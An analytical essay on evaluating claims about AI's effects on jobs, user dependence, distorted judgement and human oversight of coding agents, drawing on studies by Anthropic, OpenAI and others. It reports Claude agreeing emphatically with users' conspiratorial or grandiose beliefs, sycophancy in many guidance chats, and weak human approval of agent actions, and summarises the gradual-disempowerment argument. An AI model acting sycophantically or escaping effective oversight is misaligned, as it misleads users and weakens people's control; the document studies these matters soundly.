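Anthropic can see both the usage logs and the personnel records of its own employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined the two with surveys and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

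As the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) pointed out, agent hours are time spent on computation and using tools, whether or not anything useful results. The six-to-one ratio therefore doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. One engineer can run a dozen agents at once, and two agents that each spend an hour on the same failed approach add two hours to the total. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so much of it presumably goes unread.

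The fall in the junior share of technical hires needs to be interpreted as carefully as a fall in the share of automated tasks. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that its technical hiring grew in absolute terms. If technical hires had risen from 100 to 300, junior shares of 27% in the first period and 9% in the second would each mean 27 junior hires. But at the old share, the company would have hired 81 juniors in the second period, 54 more than it did in this example.

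There is better evidence than the timing that AI contributed. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software engineering, reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Output per person also rose. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, engineers submitted about 5.1 times as many code changes in May 2026 as in December 2025, and salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals. The researchers compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who did not during the period studied, and found that the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. But the additional code isn't necessarily good, and engineers who adopt a tool early may be the ones with the most to gain from it.

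Use of the agents was not randomly assigned, and the company was changing in many other ways. Its sales, finance and recruitment teams grew faster than its technical teams, and a firm that is suddenly famous can attract experienced people who would not have applied before. That alone could lower the junior share. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer for this question because it makes the product, its staff know how to use it, and it was growing fast enough to avoid layoffs. Wilmers and colleagues think the company could be a leading indicator for the economy, but caution that other employers cannot copy many of its practices. A slower-growing company with the same tools might hire no juniors, or might find the tools much less useful. The study shows that heavy use of agents and a sharp shift away from junior hiring can occur together at one firm, and other employers could repeat its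 method.

### Two claims

Usage data are the natural evidence for a developer's claim that "AI is used for these tasks", provided the claim names a product, a period and a unit. For example, Anthropic could claim that at least 5% of Claude.ai conversations in a week of November 2025 asked for help correcting software errors. The published figure is 6%, so the claim would hold if correcting for the classifier's false positives, as for any other label, removed less than one percentage point. Anthropic would need an error rate for that task, because a classifier can be accurate on average across thousands of tasks and still be inaccurate on one of them.

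A claim about AI use is harder to support if it mentions workers. To show that lawyers use AI to draft contracts, a developer needs to know the users' occupations, from a survey or from their accounts, because many people do tasks that belong to someone else's job. If a task appears in the data often enough, people are using AI for it, but the developer can't conclude from a task's absence that the occupation is unaffected.

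No economic index can support the claim that AI is not displacing workers, because neither a low automation share nor shallow use across many occupations shows what employers would have done without AI. The employment studies can support a narrower claim. Massenkoff and McCrory's results fit the claim that, up to early 2026, unemployment among the most exposed American workers had not risen by much more than one percentage point relative to unexposed workers.

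These data cannot support a claim that young people's hiring has held up. The 14% fall in job starts was barely significant, so its 95% confidence interval must run from just above zero to roughly 28%. If a developer had promised that AI would reduce hiring of people under 25 by no more than 5%, the data could neither confirm nor refute it. But the best estimate is nearly three times that limit, and in a safety case the developer has to convince the reviewer.

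To support the claim, a developer would need hiring figures by age, with contractors counted separately, from employers that use AI heavily and employers that use it little or not at all. The developer has records of which businesses pay for its product, when they started and how much they automate. A payroll company or a national statistics office has records of whom those businesses employ. The developer and the record holder could combine their data in a data clean room, as OpenAI did to study its users' occupations, and compare hiring before and after each employer began to use AI.

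Employers that adopt AI early may differ from the rest, so a better test would have some large customers introduce it in randomly chosen offices first. This would miss trainee places lost at rival firms, so the developer would still need figures for the whole occupation. A two-year study could also miss later harm, because a firm that stops training juniors this year may not run short of experienced staff until the 2030s.

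## Testing claims about dependence and distorted judgement

Payroll companies and statistics offices record who has a job, but nobody records who depends on a chatbot. To support a claim that its assistant doesn't make people dependent or distort their judgement, a developer has to look for signs in users' conversations or ask the users. Either way, it needs a clear definition of dependence, because the word covers several conditions that can look the same in a log.

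### Use, reliance, attachment, skill and judgement

Frequency of use is the easiest thing to measure, but people can use an assistant often without relying on it, in the sense of having trouble coping without it. A programmer may open forty chats a day and work well when the service is down, while a man who looks after his elderly father may ask one question a week and feel unable to give him his tablets without the answer. A count of messages would wrongly rank the programmer as the more reliant of the two.

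Reliance can also be good for people. A blind woman may rely completely on an AI assistant to read her mail and be more independent as a result, without being fond of the assistant. If she told it that she couldn't get through the day without it, she would be almost repeating an example that Sharma and colleagues give of severe dependency.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of companion apps, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that affection for an AI can be meaningful without harming a person's well-being or autonomy. They call it overreliance when the reliance becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the person's autonomy. A widower who chats to a companion every evening and still sees his friends on Saturdays is attached to it, but perhaps no worse off. If he starts cancelling on his friends, his reliance has begun to exclude other people.

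Sharma and colleagues discuss someone who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars. They don't count this loss of skill as disempowering, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. That is reasonable in a study of autonomy, but a ship's owner would care about the lost skill if the GPS failed at night. As with the students and their tutor, an unaided test would measure the loss better than people's own reports of what they have learned, even if those people delegate a lot of work and know the tool well.

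A patient who takes whatever her doctor prescribes is a hard case for claims about loss of independent judgement. She lets him decide, but she may have good reasons to trust him. Sharma and colleagues argue that his position could lead to harm, because he controls her treatment and shapes what she knows about her health. Whether it does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. A transcript of the appointment would show that she deferred to him, but not whether he deserved her trust.

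### The disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to have one of these effects, whether or not it does. They distinguish three kinds:

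- Reality distortion potential: the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral questions to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner when ending a relationship.

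They also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The factors are treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis.

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 random conversations on the consumer version of Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from none to severe on all seven scales.

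To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, although agreement within one level can't settle a claim about severe cases. The conversations were in English and came from users who had sent feedback, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe ones. In a separate check on 5,000 feedback conversations, the first model had discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This makes the published rates a little too low, but mistakes by Opus could make them too high or too low.

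Anthropic published the results as approximate frequencies per conversation.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
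| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The last row is odd because severe cases outnumber moderate ones. When Sharma and colleagues looked at the clusters behind it, they found a sizeable group of users who made Claude call *them* master, which is the opposite of what the scale should detect. A reviewer who saw only the rates would not have known this.

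The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software. The description of the equivalent chart on Anthropic's website gives 9.5% for relationships, so an assessor should ask for the underlying counts. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe potential for one kind of distortion, across all topics.

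In most conversations with potential for reality distortion, the suspicion or grand self-image came from the user. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its agreement. In conversations with potential for the other two kinds of distortion, users typically asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it. Claude gave some of them the exact wording of romantic messages and advised waiting three or four hours before sending them.

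### From potential to actual distortion

When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. For beliefs, the signs were statements such as "you've opened my eyes", or actions based on a false belief. For actions, the signs were mostly expressions of regret, often from people who had sent a message Claude had drafted. Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of actual value judgement distortion.

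About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048%) showed signs that reality distortion had occurred, roughly one in ten of the 7,200 or so with moderate or severe potential for it. For action distortion the proportion was about one in fifty. A user can adopt a belief during a chat, but sends a message outside it, and the chat records the mistake only if the user comes back and reports it. The difference between the proportions is therefore not evidence that beliefs are easier to distort than actions.

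Sharma and colleagues therefore consider these figures a likely lower bound. People may not notice that their judgement has changed, may notice only years later, or may regret something without telling Claude. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not connect regret expressed in a new chat to the earlier advice.

This argument is convincing about the cases the researchers missed, but the figures are a lower bound only if there are few false positives. If Opus wrongly saw signs of actual distortion in 5% of the 7,200 conversations, about half of the 720 would be mistakes. The researchers had checked this classifier against only a handful of real examples. Also, some people who believed in a conspiracy after talking to Claude would have believed in it anyway, and people regretted messages to former partners before AI could draft them. The signs are good evidence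 that something went wrong in some conversations, but they don't show how often Claude was the cause.

### Trends and approval ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked back over a year using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

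People had begun to discuss riskier topics, which may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rate rose over months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude.

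The people who give feedback may have changed too. Suppose that 1,000 users send feedback one year, including 500 who complain about failed tasks and 20 who had a potentially disempowering conversation. The next year the model is better and only 100 people complain about failures, but everything else stays the same. The number of users sending feedback falls to 600, so the potentially disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3%, although the number of such conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Anthropic could do so in future by rating a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping the ratings, without needing to keep the conversations.

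In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not think the beliefs were false. A developer therefore can't use high approval as evidence that its assistant doesn't distort people's judgement.

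These ratings could also affect future models, since developers train AI partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which predicts the responses people would like, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Training on preferences may not make the problem worse, but it is unlikely to remove it.

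### Emotional use of ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT with logs, a survey and a randomised trial (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They analysed over three million conversations, concentrating on people who used its Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined a group of heavy users and stayed in it. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

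The researchers ran 25 classifiers for emotional cues, from signs of loneliness to ChatGPT's use of pet names. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional cues became less common or stayed level for most users, but increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the increase was due to ChatGPT or to something in those users' lives, such as a bereavement.

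The survey drew 4,076 responses. Among the roughly 400 respondents whose conversations the researchers could analyse, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to detect, though respondents chose to answer a pop-up and may not be typical users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

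People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after adjusting for their answers near the start. But the study did not randomly assign how long people used it, and those who socialised less at the outset used it slightly more, so part of the link may run from isolation to use. The link was also weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

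The trial provides stronger evidence about voice. In an earlier analysis of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text, but logs alone cannot show whether voice makes people emotional. Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign that voice had this effect, which suggests that people who want emotional conversations choose voice.

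Among heavy users, those given impersonal topics became more dependent on ChatGPT than those who could choose their own. A classifier that detects emotional content could therefore miss people who depend on ChatGPT for practical help.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered about 4.5 million conversations, of which 2.9% were emotional or personal exchanges, mostly requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Users' language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages, but people often begin by describing a problem, so this may partly reflect how conversations normally go. Anthropic didn't follow users over time and acknowledged that it had not studied dependence.

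Anthropic's next study of the subject, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. About 6% of these sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic (it agreed or praised too readily) in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The 25% is higher than the 8% in the disempowerment study partly because it counts any sycophancy and covers only conversations in which people asked what to do. Filtering for unique users stops heavy users from dominating the figures, but it also removes the repeated conversations that could reveal dependence.

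### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives estimates per user as well as per message.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

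Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million at about that time. With 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that it may revise the estimates substantially as its methods improve.

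The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a person, who may also send many ordinary ones. If people who show signs of attachment sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages would show those signs. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the figure for users covers only explicit signs while the figure for messages includes implicit ones.

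Neither column shows how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the annual share of users is still 0.15%, a small group with a lasting problem. If they are different people each week, and the user base stays the same, the share could reach 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, with each person affected for only a week. OpenAI could find out which case is closer by counting how many of one week's flagged accounts were also flagged the week before.

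OpenAI also tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations. Its automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of those involving emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests are useful for comparing two models before release, but they can't replace the weekly estimates because they don't measure how many users are in trouble. The weekly estimates don't show whether the better replies helped anyone.

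### A low rate does not show that harm is low

The simplest objection to treating a low rate as reassuring is that a widely used product can still produce many cases. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential at the rate they found. A developer may fairly reply that any product with so many users will have some bad outcomes, but it then has to argue that the number is acceptable rather than that the percentage is small.

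A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the product for. Suppose that 760 out of a million conversations have severe potential, and programmers then add 500,000 harmless ones. The rate falls from 0.076% to 0.051%, although the number of conversations with severe potential hasn't changed. Software accounted for about 40% of the conversations in the disempowerment study, so a developer should report the rate for personal topics separately.

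Repeated use makes the number of people affected uncertain. If 100,000 people have ten conversations each and 760 of the conversations have severe potential, those 760 could involve as many as 760 people, or as few as 76 if every conversation those people have is affected. The concentrated case is probably worse, because a person who hears every day that a conspiracy is real has little chance to recover their judgement. Phang and colleagues found that a small group accounts for much of the emotional use, which suggests that severe conversations are also somewhat concentrated.

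An average can hide a small group of heavy users. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026. OpenAI also put the share who use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row at under 2%. If 98 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and two spend four hours, the average is 14.6 minutes. The 2% figure also needs a time period, because 2% on any one day could be a much larger share over a school year.

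On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen teen accounts that it had set up for testing. Parents received alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders late or not at all. OpenAI objected that much of the testing might have ended before the alerts became active. The sample was too small to estimate a failure rate, but the testers knew what each account had discussed, so they could identify missed alerts, which are hard to find in the company's own figures.

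Some harm never appears in chat logs. A man who loses his savings after a confident forecast may cancel his subscription without explaining why, and a woman who sees less of her friends may never mention it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looked for such harm by surveying users of Character.AI, a companion service, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the link. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment may not fully correct for who dropped out. People also chose how much to use the service, so something else, such as a divorce, could explain both the use and the lower well-being.

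### A high rate does not show that the product is harmful

People may turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, as nearly all callers to a crisis helpline are, so signs of distress in its conversations don't show that it caused the distress. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites a survey in which 22.2% of Americans aged 18 to 21 had consulted AI for mental health advice, and notes that 40% of adolescents with a major depressive episode in 2023 received no treatment. Some Claude users told it they had come because they could not afford or reach a professional. If a developer made its chatbot better at supporting such people, more of them might use it, which would raise the share of conversations with signs of crisis.

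Conversations can show signs of overreliance without showing harm. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika, after excluding transcripts that were purely roleplay. Human annotators found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the AI's judgement, in 72 conversations (63.2%), and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). A developer that counted all 72 as harmful would report six times as many harmful conversations as the annotators observed.

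The 10.5% comes from donated chats, and people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, so it is not a rate for companion apps in general. It also misses harm that users never mention. But certain behaviours often occurred with harm, so they could serve as warning signs, especially when several recur in the same person's conversations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to such patterns rather than to a single message.

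Whether a chatbot helps or harms the people who show these signs depends on what they would have done without it. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as friends or a professional, but says it cannot tell from transcripts whom they would have asked instead. Using Claude instead of seeing a doctor could have a very different effect from using it instead of lying awake alone.

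A developer can get part of the answer by randomising a feature. OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats would have ended by then anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the reminders work. If OpenAI withheld the reminder in a random half of eligible chats, comparing the two halves would show the reminder's effect on time spent. Phang and colleagues argue that participants in experiments on emotional well-being should know about the experiment and agree to it.

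With consent, the same design could test a claim about dependence. The company could turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats for a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers. The claim could be that after six months, those who kept the memory would score no more than 0.1 points higher than the others on the five-point dependence scale from the MIT trial. The company would have to recruit mainly from the heaviest users, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.15% of users a week, a random sample of 981 people would include only one or two who showed signs of emotional attachment in a given week.

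## Testing claims about delegation to AI

Claims about delegation to AI are hard to test because usage logs record what people hand to the system much better than how they review its output. Delegating a great deal of work to a system doesn't necessarily mean depending on it, and a person who checks every line can still depend on it.

### What an agent's log can measure

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and a programmer, Amira, asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the code, changes three files, runs some tests and stops after 12 minutes. The log shows how long it worked, whether Amira approved each action, and whether she interrupted. A classifier can use the log to rate how much she left to the agent's judgement, such as where to look for the fault, and how much damage a mistake could do. A mistake could do little damage if the agent works on a test copy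 of the shop, but a lot if it refunds real customers.

All five measures can change even if people check the work as carefully as before.

| Measure | What else can change it |
|---|---|
| Time before the agent stops | Faster models, bigger tasks, an influx of new users |
| Approval of each action | The product's default setting |
| Interruptions | Longer turns, or an agent that gets stuck |
| Judgement left to the agent | The type of work, since a website involves more choices than a translation |
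| Consequences of the actions | Tests and simulations that look like real use |

None of them covers what Amira does before the agent starts or after it stops. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that developers begin overseeing the agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue as they verify the results. If Amira spends an hour writing precise instructions and another hour reading the changed files, the log may show one prompt and no interruptions.

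### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a sample of about a million single actions by agents that customers had built on its API.

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain this, because the increase was smooth across model releases. From mid-January the figure fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. Because the figure can change when new users arrive,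 it can't show that any one person is delegating more.

At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

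Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise AI as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 57% said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

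Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also fits this reading. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions at intermediate level or above reached a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. So the people who delegated the most work per instruction were often those best able to judge it. However, the classifier rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude and what they asked it to verify, so the comparison is not independent evidence that checking leads to success.

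The same approval and interruption figures could also mean that people supervise less. Beginners interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, but if beginners' turns last one minute and experienced users' turns last two, beginners interrupt three times per hour of agent work and experienced users 2.7 times. Some interruptions also have little to do with supervision. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the agent probably gave up earlier.

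Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, which Anthropic also took as a good sign. The count alone can't establish that a rise in interruptions reflects closer attention or that a fall reflects better work by the agent. The staff figures are more persuasive because the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

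### What approval is worth

Newer figures suggest that approving each action was never a strong form of supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That might be appropriate if 97% of the requests are harmless, so the company tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

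The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than Amira would. But the decline within a session suggests that people stop reading the requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so a user who replaces manual approval with that check may be safer. However, Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted customers to adopt. Users paid more attention to larger choices and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

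The rise in automatic approval is therefore less alarming than it looks, because many people gave up a check that caught little, though they may not have replaced it with anything. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code now start with permission checks switched off. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so recent approval rates are much weaker evidence of what users would choose.

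Researchers outside the company can check some of these figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported a failure, so counting only interruptions misses most of the times users objected to the agent's work.

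Baumann and colleagues also had the code that people kept, which makes their data more useful for judging supervision. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of that code. Users objected about as often in those sessions as in others, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. If frequent objections were enough to keep security flaws down, the rates should have been closer. Part of the difference may come from the kind of project, since a program that handles passwords has more places for such flaws than one that draws charts. The programmers were also early adopters working in public, and may not resemble company staff.

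To find out whether experienced users supervise better or just less, a developer needs to know which mistakes they catch. It could recruit software teams, plant serious errors in some of the agent's finished work, and remove any that the teams miss before the code goes live. If experienced users interrupt more and catch a larger share of the errors than beginners on similar tasks, their supervision is probably better. If they interrupt more but catch a smaller share, the frequency of interruptions is a misleading measure of supervision. The developer should also record whether users opened the changed files before accepting the changes.

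The change of default offers another test. Customers on Enterprise plans kept the old default at first, so a developer could use the difference-in-differences method to compare how the rate of serious faults changed in their accounts and in the accounts that switched. Large companies may have been changing their review practices at the same time, so randomly choosing which accounts switch first would be more reliable.

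### How much is at stake

A long unsupervised turn matters less when the agent is tidying a test file than when it is moving money. In the API sample, Claude rated each action for risk and for autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Anthropic found that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions.

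Human involvement was less common in more complex work, appearing in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they didn't. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A customer might also review the finished work in its own software, where Anthropic can't see it.

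Counting single actions can understate how often customers' tasks have irreversible results. If an agent edits 200 draft replies and then sends one email, only one of its 201 actions (0.5%) is irreversible, but the task as a whole has an irreversible result. The count can also overstate irreversible results, because Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades really took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. To support a safety claim about payments or medical records, a developer would have to count completed tasks and confirm with its customers which were real.

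### The same task in chat and in an agent

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index compared how much people leave to Claude in different products. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations scored low, while websites, games and presentations, which require many choices, scored high. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

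About a third of this gap arose because people use Claude Code for different kinds of output. The other two thirds, roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegate more of the work to Claude Code even when the output is the same kind. In Anthropic's example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, one of its mid-range models. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people who like to delegate may also prefer Claude Code.

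The number of rounds in a chat is an unreliable measure of how much the user contributed, since a single prompt can contain a detailed outline that took all morning to write, and a chat with 13 rounds may consist largely of requests to shorten the text. The average also treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, which is hard to justify. It is more useful for comparing products than for deciding whether a score of 3.5 is too high.

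Asking who made which decisions is more informative. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Amira would decide that the shop must stop charging people twice, and the agent would decide how to fix it. This is compatible with Google's finding that people seldom ask AI to complete non-routine cognitive work from start to finish. It would be worrying if users' share of planning decisions fell year after year, particularly in work where mistakes are hard to undo.

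Figures on the amount of use can't show a change in how much people delegate to AI. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that weekly requests per active business user to its large reasoning models had grown 3.5 times since April, while all requests had grown 1.4 times. The six agent hours for every employee hour at Anthropic also measure volume. In both cases, people may have reviewed all of the AI's work or none of it.

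### What people who delegate say about it

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and calculated the share of each respondent's sessions that counted as automation. Heavier delegators, those with a higher share, were more optimistic about AI's effects over the next year on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and on the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. They were also more likely to feel that AI had made their skills more valuable. Overall, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and this proportion was about the same among heavy and light delegators.

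These answers count against the idea that people who delegate feel they are becoming less capable. But enthusiasm for AI could lead people both to delegate more and to expect good things from it. Anthropic tried to adjust for this using how long respondents had used Claude, and the results hardly changed. However, length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, since some people started early because their employer told them to.

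The survey is also likely to miss the people delegation has harmed most. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, excluding infrequent ones, and heard only from those who chose to answer. If 100 people hand most of their work to Claude, and 30 of them lose their jobs and stop using it, the survey can reach only the other 70. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

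It is hard for people to judge their own learning. A programmer may learn to plan larger projects while forgetting how to trace a fault by hand, and could truthfully say that she is learning more than ever. Anthropic concedes that skills can erode even as they become more valuable and as people report learning more. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise agents, describes the effort it takes them to maintain enough understanding of code they did not write. A programmer who has lost that understanding may not notice until the agent fails.

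A company could measure skill directly by giving agents to a random half of a group of volunteers for six months, then asking all the volunteers to find faults in unfamiliar code unaided. It should report the results for junior staff separately, because they may fail to acquire a skill that senior staff already have. The survey's forecasts are easier to check, since Anthropic could ask the same people a year later what had happened to their pay and jobs.

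### From single choices to institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many sensible decisions to delegate to AI could together leave humanity without influence over the institutions it depends on, even if no AI system seeks power. Governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse orders. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less, as an example of what happens when this dependence weakens.

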